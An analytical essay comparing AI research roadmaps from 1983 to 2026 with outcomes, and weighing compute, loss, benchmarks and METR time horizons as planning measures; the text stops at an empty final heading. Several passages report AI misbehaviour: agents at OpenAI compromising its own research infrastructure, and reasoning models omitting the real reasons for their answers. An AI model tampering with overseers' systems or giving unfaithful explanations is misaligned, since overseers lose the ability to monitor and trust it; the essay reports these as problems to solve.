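The American military wrote a roadmap for AI in 1983, nine years before the chip makers met in Texas to write their first, and researchers and companies have written others since. Two of them, from 1983 and 2019, contain enough dated goals to compare with what happened. In both cases, engineers reached some of the goals with a method the planners had left out.

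### Strategic Computing and the driverless vehicle

In October 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for long-term research, set out a plan in *Strategic Computing* to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Japan had begun a national project with similar aims the year before. DARPA's plan named three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for combat pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group manage a battle. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years.

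The plan's main chart resembles the layered page that Phaal and Muller later described. Applications are at the top, with functions such as vision and speech below them, then computer designs, then chips, and finally shared tools and networks. DARPA used the word "pull" for the way each application would create demand for the technology beneath it. The planners chose applications that would need an ambitious but feasible level of vision, speech or reasoning at set points in time. They then coordinated the timelines so that a demonstration in a given year would have the vision software it needed and a computer fast enough to run it.

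The dates also helped sell the programme. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought a phrase like "technology base" meant little to people outside computing. According to an essay from the Good Science Project, he wanted to tell them which new weapons they would get and when.

The vehicle had the clearest measure, its speed. The table compares the targets with the results, both from the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

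| Target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 km/h on roads | 1985 | Averaged 3 km/h over 1 km in 1985, and reached 10 km/h over 4 km in 1986 |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles on roads | 1986 | Avoided them in 1987 |
| Up to 5 km/h off roads | 1987 | Drove at 3.5 to 5 km/h in trials that began in August 1987, and completed about 75 percent of the runs |
| Up to 10 km/h off roads | 1989 | Not reached in those trials, which lasted about a year |
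| Up to 80 km/h on roads | 1990 | Reached 20 km/h in 1987; a different system passed 80 km/h in 1991 |

The early targets were well chosen, since the vehicle met most of them within about a year of the date. But the conditions were easy, because the vehicle followed roads only in dry weather and daylight, and the organisers picked cross-country routes without obstacles too small for it to detect. The last off-road target was harder than it looks, since a person driving a pickup truck over the same course managed only 10 km/h.

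The 80 km/h target was demanding because the vehicle's laser scanner could detect obstacles only within 20 metres and took just two images a second. At 80 km/h a vehicle travels 22 metres a second, so it would cross the scanner's whole range in less than a second. A car braking hard from that speed needs about 35 metres to stop. Driving safely that fast required a sensor with a much longer range and a computer that could interpret the images more quickly. Chip makers derived requirements from feature size in much the same way.

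ALVINN, the system that finally passed 80 km/h, came from Carnegie Mellon University. Earlier road-following programs identified the road by its colour, and engineers had to adjust them by hand for each road and each kind of light. ALVINN was a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and it learned which features of the scene mattered from a person's driving. Neural networks had been out of favour in machine vision for nearly 20 years, until researchers found a practical way to train networks with several layers. DARPA's 1983 list of seven areas of technology to build on began with expert systems, programs that apply rules written down from human specialists, and did not mention neural networks.

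The programme still deserves some credit for ALVINN, because Carnegie Mellon was one of its contractors. DARPA had funded broad research as well as the demonstrations, and that research produced the faster method, but too late for DARPA's own vehicle to use it.

Speed was an incomplete measure of driving ability, and a planner who looked only at speed would have thought the problem was solved too early. In the late 1980s, a vehicle built by a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich drove itself at 100 km/h on the autobahn, well above DARPA's final target. But its system relied on simple detectors for the edges of the road, could not detect obstacles, and was confused by shadows and puddles.

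The other two applications fared no better as tests of machine intelligence. The pilot's assistant worked in simulators but did not enter service. In *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned, Roland and Shiman (2002) put the programme's cost at about $1 billion over ten years. They credit it with real advances in computing but conclude that DARPA never worked out how to coordinate the separate lines of research. *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the programme's goals kept changing. DARPA later set aside integrated systems and mostly funded vision, speech and planning as separate subjects.

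DARPA failed even though it controlled the money and could tell contractors what to deliver and when, which the chip makers' committee could not do. But chip makers already knew how to shrink a transistor, and each group could work out what it would have to do for the next step. Nobody in 1983 knew what kind of program would let a machine see. DARPA could set a date for the vision software and calculate how fast a computer it would need, but the calculation depended on a guess about how the software would work.

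### A landscape of tasks and a school for machines

The next attempt came from researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to draw up a roadmap. The workshop led to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Goertzel and colleagues, 2012).

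Its 12 co-authors agreed on the goal of human-level intelligence, which they defined, following the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, as a machine's ability to do most of the jobs that people are paid to do. They also agreed on a list of abilities, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and on seven scenarios that could serve as milestones. In one, a system learns to play a wide range of video games. Others involve preschool activities, reading comprehension and school lessons. In another, proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee.

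The researchers did not agree on a route. Some were building systems that reason with symbols, others were working on neural networks or robots, and each approach would reach the scenarios in a different order. The paper therefore describes a landscape that researchers could cross by different paths. It includes no dates, and by the definitions used so far, it is closer to a research agenda with tests attached than to a technology roadmap.

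The scenarios are still useful tests, but AI has not met them in the order that children would. The paper drew heavily on developmental psychology, in which physical play comes before reading and reading before advanced study. Language models were passing university-level exams by 2023, when robots still could not do much of what a four-year-old does with blocks and crayons. A laboratory that had insisted on completing the preschool scenario first would have missed the fastest route to the later ones.

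The video game developer Marek Rosa founded the company GoodAI in Prague. Its 2016 framework described a curriculum for machines, in which each skill would make the next one easier to learn. GoodAI's researchers would build some skills into the system and teach it the rest in a "School for AI". *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015), written by researchers at Facebook, had proposed something similar, with a simulated teacher giving a learning program gradually harder tasks in plain language. Both plans ordered skills by which had to come first, not by year.

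In 2016 GoodAI also founded the AI Roadmap Institute to collect and compare different groups' plans for reaching general AI. This was a sensible response to the disagreement at the 2009 workshop, because a comparison can at least show which problems groups expect to share even when they disagree about the route. The institute published comparisons and a survey of unsolved problems, then turned to workshops on the danger of a race to build AI. It did not produce a shared timetable that other laboratories adopted. GoodAI itself had moved to a different design by 2019.

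Neither curriculum became the way companies built capable AI. Developers of language models instead trained a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous and mostly unordered body of text, and the network learned grammar, facts and some reasoning together rather than one skill at a time.

### The 2019 community roadmap

The most detailed public roadmap for AI is *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019). Yolanda Gil was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Bart Selman was about to succeed her. The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists propose research to the government, had asked them to lead the work.

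The organisers held three workshops between November 2018 and January 2019, with 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organisations. More than 500 people then attended a public meeting on a preliminary version, and the organisers circulated drafts for comment until the summer. The process was much like that of the early chip roadmaps, with specialist groups followed by a large review. The main difference was that academic institutions outnumbered companies by more than four to one, whereas chip makers and their suppliers had written most of the chip roadmap.

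Each workshop covered one priority area:

- Integrated intelligence: combining separate abilities in one system, adapting it to a person or organisation, and giving it a large store of knowledge about the world.
- Meaningful interaction: working with people through speech, gesture and text, and earning their trust.
- Self-aware learning: building systems that learn causes as well as correlations, know the limits of their knowledge, keep working as the world changes, and control robots.

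For each topic within these areas, the participants wrote a goal for 2040 and milestones for 5, 10, 15 and, in a few cases, 20 years ahead. The roadmap came out in August 2019, so the milestones fall in 2024, 2029, 2034 and 2039. The roadmap also includes short stories that show what the goals would mean in practice. In one, a new mosquito-borne disease spreads in the summer of 2031, and AI systems run experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and find a vaccine.

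Some milestones are easy to check. For example, within ten years users were to handle at least 80 percent of the maintenance and extension of an AI system through ordinary interaction with it, without calling in an engineer. Many others are so vague that no one could show they had been missed. One ten-year milestone is that AI systems "will combine a broad spectrum of components and learning mechanisms", which a generous reader could have counted as met in 2019. The roadmap also had no common measure, like feature size for chips, to link its parts, so a robotics milestone could slip by five years without changing any date in the sections on language or memory.

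The main purpose of Gil and Selman's roadmap was to persuade the federal government to pay for research. It proposed national AI research centres that would each receive about $100 million a year for at least ten years, enough for roughly 100 professors, 200 engineers and 500 students. The National Science Foundation began funding a network of AI institutes in 2020, but each received about $4 million a year for five years, a twenty-fifth of the annual amount the roadmap had proposed.

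### Six of its goals, seven years later

The milestones seldom come with a test, so scoring them takes some judgement. The table gives six that are specific enough to try.

| Goal | Due | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a conversation that changes topic and returns to earlier ones | 2034 | Met |
| Read a textbook, work the exercises and write customised teaching material | 2034 | Met |
| Follow a long sequence of events with many actors, such as a film | 2034 | Largely met |
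| Discover and explain new causal models worth publishing in a journal | 2039 | Partly met |
| Explain its own actions effectively | 2034 | Not met |
| Handle arbitrary objects dexterously in any setting | 2039 | Not met |

The conversation goal was met first. In 2019 the participants described most conversational programs as "little more than chatbots" and expected an extended conversation on a single topic to take five years. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could change topic and return to an earlier one within a conversation. By 2025 it could also draw on a user's previous conversations, a milestone that took about six years instead of the expected 15.

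Language models could answer most textbook questions by 2023. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and models have since gone well beyond that level. Writing new lessons, the second half of the goal, was easier for language models than answering the questions. In September 2025 Google released an experimental tool that rewrites textbook material to suit a student's school year and interests.

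The participants also specified the method for the film goal. Systems were to follow the events "through analogy and abduction" (abduction is reasoning to the most likely explanation). In February 2024 Google demonstrated Gemini 1.5, a model that could answer questions about the plot of a 44-minute silent film and find a scene from a rough sketch. Google had trained one network on text, images and video, and made it able to take in a very large amount of material at once, without building separate modules for analogy or abduction.

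The causal discovery milestone is harder to judge. In early 2025 researchers at Imperial College London asked Google's "AI co-scientist", a group of language model agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top answer was that the DNA attaches itself to the tails of different viruses, which the Imperial team had already found in the laboratory but not yet published. This causal explanation was good enough for a journal, and it came 14 years before the milestone's date. But people had chosen the question and done the experiments, and an earlier paper from the same group contained part of the answer. The milestone describes a system that discovers, explains and applies a causal model, and of these three tasks the co-scientist did the explaining best.

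The goal of self-explanation is further off than it looks. Language models produce fluent explanations on request, but it is hard to know whether those explanations are true. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with a hint to the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. The 2019 participants wanted explanations so that users would know when to trust a system, but an explanation that omits the real reason can mislead them about this. The problem remains in newer models, and OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

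Robots have made progress on the earlier steps. The ten-year milestone, due in 2029, includes handling unfamiliar objects, cloth and liquids. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it often made mistakes. The 20-year goal includes safely moving and assisting elderly people, a task in which a robot can't make many mistakes. Robots still fall short partly because they lack training data. The internet supplied language models with trillions of words, but there was no comparable record of what hands feel and do.

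The roadmap was therefore far too cautious about language and about tasks that a system can learn from text, while its dates for robots and for trustworthy explanations may still prove about right or too early. As with chips, the roadmap was better at identifying problems than at predicting their timing. One 15-year milestone was for AI memory systems to keep a clear distinction between real memories, plausible reconstructions and "imaginings". Written three years before ChatGPT, it is a good description of the problem users now call hallucination, in which a model states an invention as fact.

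### The method the roadmap left out

In every case where AI met a goal early, the main reason was that companies trained much larger neural networks on much more text, and later on images and video, then trained them further with human feedback and with problems whose answers a computer can check. The 2019 roadmap gave this approach almost no attention. It noted in general terms that progress depends on computing power and large datasets, but its research priorities did not include scaling up language models.

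"A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US" (2019) treated the need for huge amounts of training data as a weakness and called for systems that could learn from a few examples. It proposed an open, machine-readable database of facts to rival Google's, which held about 70 billion. On language, it discussed recurrent neural networks, an older design, and recommended combining networks with symbolic logic. It also made a priority of a "science of integration" for assembling intelligent systems from parts. Language models made much of this plan less urgent, because a single network learned facts, language and some reasoning from the same text.

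Evidence of what large language models could do was just becoming available. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), in February 2019, a month after the last workshop and almost six months before the final roadmap. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs and attempt tasks it had no specific training for. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published measurements showing that language models improved predictably with size, data and computing power. GPT-3, about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, followed in May. If the workshops had taken place 18 months later, the roadmap would probably have looked quite different.

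The way the participants worked made their mistake more likely, though it would be unfair to blame them for missing what most of their colleagues also missed. Workshops of specialists tend to produce a list of problems and milestones for each speciality, and no specialist has a reason to propose that one general method will overtake the rest. When the chip planners disagreed about the future, they fell back on extending Moore's law. AI had no accepted trend of that kind in 2019, so the participants extended their existing research programmes.

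The participants also misjudged where the important work would happen. Gil and Selman describe industry as mainly interested in practical, near-term results, and university researchers as studying the fundamental long-term questions. Within a year, almost no university could afford the experiments that changed the field. A funding agency that followed the roadmap closely in 2020 would have supported useful work on causation, robots and trust, but had no warning of the approach that was about to reach many of the roadmap's language goals a decade early.

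The document's boldest prediction, made in its introduction, is that even after 20 years AI systems "will be far from having general intelligent capabilities". With 13 years left, this is already difficult to defend. One model can now discuss a film, teach a textbook chapter, write software and carry out research tasks that would take a specialist days. Anyone who planned a career or a safety programme around this prediction would have expected much more time than they got.

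### Deadlines set by single companies

Since 2023 the most closely watched target dates have come from frontier AI companies. Unlike the 2019 participants, a company that announces a date for its own system controls much of the work needed to meet it. But it can change or drop the goal when it likes.

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. The goal had a deadline and a computing budget, but no intermediate milestones that would have shown outsiders whether the work was on schedule.

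Anthropic has a similar target for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This is closer to a roadmap entry because it names a needed capability and a year. But to check it, an outsider would need a list of the problems and an agreed way to measure how many the method had found.

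The best-known target dates set by AI companies are for automating AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two in a livestream in October 2025. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that OpenAI aimed to have a research assistant as capable as an intern by September 2026 and a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the second date as March 2028. Altman wrote at the time that the company might completely fail to meet these goals.

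OpenAI declared the first goal met on 6 September 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a research intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had judged this by its own metrics. OpenAI had also chosen the goal and the definition, so its announcement is weaker evidence than a result on a test that someone else set in advance.

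OpenAI's published figures support the claim. Until June 2026, AI agents worked fewer total hours for its research organisation than people did. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The typical researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. eWeek points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Three agents might spend a day on work that a person could finish in a morning or would not have bothered to do.

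Success rates are more informative, and they generally rose between January and July. But an AI classifier scored the sessions, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and these tasks are much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents did. This is compatible with the word "intern", since an intern works under supervision, but it is far short of the 2028 goal.

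The October 2025 date was a good forecast. Unlike the 2019 participants, OpenAI was predicting 11 months ahead for a research programme it controlled, using a method it already had. The chip and storage roadmaps were also most reliable over short periods and with established technology. The March 2028 date is a harder test, because an automated researcher would have to choose problems and judge results, which people at OpenAI still do.

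The company also had to slow some of its work toward the first goal. In July 2026 it discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted its strongest class of models, called Astra, to more secure systems. The computing power used for training and experiments on those models fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved about 85 percent of the freed computing power to other models.

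OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace with capabilities, and that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement. Its announcement gives a date for the automated researcher, March 2028, but none for the safeguards. OpenAI could work back from that date, as the van maker did from its sale date, to find the month by which it must be able to detect an agent tampering with its research systems, leaving time to test the method before the automated researcher starts work.

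## Whether AI has a measure that can carry dates

Chip makers could build a roadmap around feature size because engineers could measure it, it shrank steadily, smaller features mattered to buyers because they made chips cheaper, and every supplier could derive its own requirements from it.

AI has four main candidates for such a measure, but none of them has all four properties. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Benchmarks are standard tests. The time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

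| | Measurable | Improves steadily | Matters to buyers | Implies requirements for suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size in the 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for chips, buildings and power |
| Loss | Yes, but hard to compare between companies | In bursts | Only indirectly | Partly, through compute |
| Benchmark scores | Yes | Only until models reach the top | Sometimes | No |
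| Time horizon | Yes, with wide margins of error | Yes, though the rate has changed | Partly | No |

### Training compute and loss

Training compute is the AI measure most like feature size in its usefulness to suppliers. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, and developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars. If a company plans a training run four times as large for next year, chip makers, builders and power companies can each calculate what they must deliver.

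But customers pay for what a model can do, and compute alone does not determine that. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms cut the compute required for a given performance to about a third of the previous year's level each year. At that rate, a result that takes 27 units of compute today would take one unit in three years. A customer could therefore learn little about the models of 2029 from a compute target for that year.

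Loss is closer to ability. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. As compute grows, loss falls along a curve called a power law:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

C is the training compute, and E is the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. If α is 0.15, which is close to published estimates, ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^−0.15, or 0.71. The next tenfold increase removes another 29 percent of what is left. Genewein and colleagues find that such scaling laws have predicted progress very well over a limited range, though they also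 cite cases where simple versions fail.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. A roadmap could give a date for a loss of 0.70, but a hospital or a security agency could not use it to learn which abilities would arrive on that date.

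Even the date would be uncertain, because nobody knows where the floor is. Suppose α is 0.15 and a company wants to cut its model's loss from 0.76 to 0.69. If the floor is 0.30, the removable part of the loss has to fall from 0.46 to 0.39, which takes 3 times the compute. If the floor is 0.60, it has to fall from 0.16 to 0.09, which takes 46 times the compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, the company would need about ten months in the first case and nearly three years in the second.

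Loss also measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason at length, so anyone tracking loss alone would have thought progress had nearly stopped. Loss is hard to compare between companies too, because they use different test data and split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's published figures were measured on its internal code, which no competitor can use as a test.

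### Benchmarks that expire

A benchmark score is easy to report, and a customer can see what the test covers. But models soon reach the top of the scale, which researchers call saturation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models under human direction, gives the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Later models all scored just below the 90 percent that human experts achieve, so the test was hardly any use for comparing them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, an early score was about 8 percent. By early 2026 the best model in the review had reached 37 percent, and that November Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

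ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a milestone can become obsolete. The benchmark tests reasoning by having a model figure out unfamiliar environments for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A planner who at launch had set a milestone of 50 percent for 2029 would have had to replace it within eight months.

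Astra got that score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent. Astra would therefore have both met and missed an 80 percent milestone in the same month, unless the planner had also specified the software around the model.

Benchmarks saturate partly because developers succeed at improving whatever the field measures. Sarma and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Test questions can also leak into training data. In one experiment they cite, researchers hid an answer option from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing text 57 percent of the time. Sarma and colleagues recommend secret test sets and benchmarks with new questions every month. These would make each score more trustworthy, but a roadmap also needs scores that can be compared across years,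 which is harder when the questions keep changing.

One remedy is to place all the tests on a common scale, using models that have taken several of them. But *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does on a thermometer. This is a serious problem for anyone asking whether progress is speeding up, but it matters less for a roadmap, which can work with uneven steps if people know what each step will let a model do.

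At least one measure in AI has been used to predict a date correctly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how a 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess ratings have no maximum and cover people and machines on the same scale, but they measure only chess.

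### What a time horizon measures

The time horizon has no maximum either, and it covers more kinds of work. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score, and pays skilled people to do them against the clock. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. In a simple form, the curve is:

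p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of about 7 hours and a 21 percent chance of completing a 100-hour task.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work without help. It also averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

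Investors watch the measure closely. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart to Moore's law and reports that AI companies try to outdo one another's scores. Customers, however, want to know what a model can do in their own offices. At OpenAI, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. At about the same time, the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. His comparison of growth rates uses OpenAI's figures for only June to October, but the gap itself is large. A forecast date for reaching 270 hours on METR's tasks would therefore not show when AI could do 270 hours of an actual job.

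The time horizon is weakest as a guide for suppliers. A chip maker cannot work out from a target of 270 hours how many chips to build, nor can a data company work out what data to collect, because a developer could reach the target with a larger model, more training on problems with checkable answers, or better software around the model. Chip engineers also had several ways to print a 100-nanometre line, but whichever they chose, the mask, the resist and the measuring instruments all had to work at 100 nanometres.

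### How far ahead the trend reaches

In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270 by late 2027. A task of that length would take a person working 40 hours a week almost seven weeks.

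The chip roadmaps looked 15 years ahead. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for that long, it would double 50 times and grow by a factor of about a million billion. The resulting task would take 15 trillion working years, or about 47 full careers for each of the 8 billion people alive. A figure that large has no practical use in planning.

In the 1992 chip roadmap, the capacity of a memory chip was to double ten times in 15 years, from 16 megabits to 16,384. At the current rate, the time horizon would double ten times in three years. By this comparison, a three-year AI roadmap would be about as ambitious as the chip makers' 15-year one.

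Three years is probably still too long, because the rate is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but 89 days for models since 2024. The table starts from 27 hours and applies these two rates and the November one.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 460 hours | 8,000 hours | 136,000 hours |
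| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | 28,000 hours |
| 196 days | 98 hours | 360 hours | 1,300 hours |

The highest figure is about five times the lowest after one year and about a hundred times after three. The dates are less uncertain than the levels, which is useful for a roadmap because it has to give dates for when things will be needed. At these rates, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, between spring 2028 and early 2030. When a quantity grows this fast, even a large error in its level equals only a few months of growth.

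The rate could also move outside this range. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. By November the pace was still about tenfold a year. Progress could also speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi describes a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, dates based on a fixed doubling time will be too late.

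*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a one-year forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The forecaster soon thought this too low, because early in the year METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In November the best public models measured up to 27 hours, close to the original median. One successful forecast is weak evidence, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. But the result fell within the forecast range, which was narrow enough to plan with. The trend seems able to support plans for about one year, and rough ones for two.

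### METR's own doubts

METR has been open about the weaknesses of its measure, most of which get worse as models improve. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, it had 31 that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 26. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

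Small choices in the analysis have large effects because there are few tasks left that the best models fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That gap equals 13 months of progress at the current pace. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, and it had added longer tasks by November.

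The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, but a forecast date would move by only about four months. However, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this had distorted the trend.

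A year of progress also means different things at different points on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty is more regular above 30 minutes, which is reassuring for forecasts that start from today's models.

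METR's tasks also favour what AI does best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train on them directly. METR has also begun testing judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A roadmap based on the time horizon would leave out this kind of work, which is important in planning for automated research.

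Timing people on the hardest tasks may eventually become impossible. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. With 270-hour tasks, it would take 27,000 hours and cost over $8 million. A 2,700-hour task would occupy one person for 16 months, and at the current rate the horizon would grow more than twentyfold in that time. Within about two years, METR would have to rely almost entirely on estimates of how long its hardest tasks take.

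### Dates by intuition

Planners who have no measure to extrapolate tend to guess. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) made this criticism of roadmaps for robotics and related fields, many of which came from the military. He wrote that the roadmaps rarely included an explanation of their methods, and that milestones often seemed to be placed 5, 10 and 15 years ahead by intuition. Most of the milestones were qualitative, and different roadmaps divided the same field in different ways. He knew of no detailed roadmap for AI itself at the time, but the 2019 community roadmap for AI closely fits his description.

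Brundage also drew on studies of past forecasts, which found that short-term forecasts had generally done better than long-term ones, and numerical forecasts better than verbal ones. In AI, forecasts based on an explicit model had beaten those based on intuition. METR's trend addresses part of his criticism, since a planner can now derive a date for next year and show the calculation, but it does not help with a date 15 years away.

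Specialists in forecasting had similar doubts. In a 2020 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 12 experts scored research questions about forecasting AI from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. They used the Delphi method, in which participants respond separately, see a summary, and then respond again. The experts gave their highest importance score, 4.62, to finding the best way to validate forecasts, and their lowest feasibility score, 2.13, to the question of how effective long-term forecasting can be. They scored that second question 4.1 for importance. Only eight or nine people scored each of these questions, so small differences between scores mean little, but 2.13 was far below the average of 3.35.

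Six years later, the review by Sarma and colleagues concluded that forecasts of artificial general intelligence still could not be validated against a track record, because the event has not happened, and that few outsiders had tested the most influential models. The forecasts have also changed considerably. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the median was 2047. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of human labour instead, the median was 2116. A roadmap based on these surveys would have had to move its target date 13 years earlier after one year, and the choice of question in 2023 would have changed that date by 69 years.

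Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use such forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, and that they decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. One of their examples is the arrival of an AI system that can complete a several-week software project by itself.

### A short roadmap with ranges

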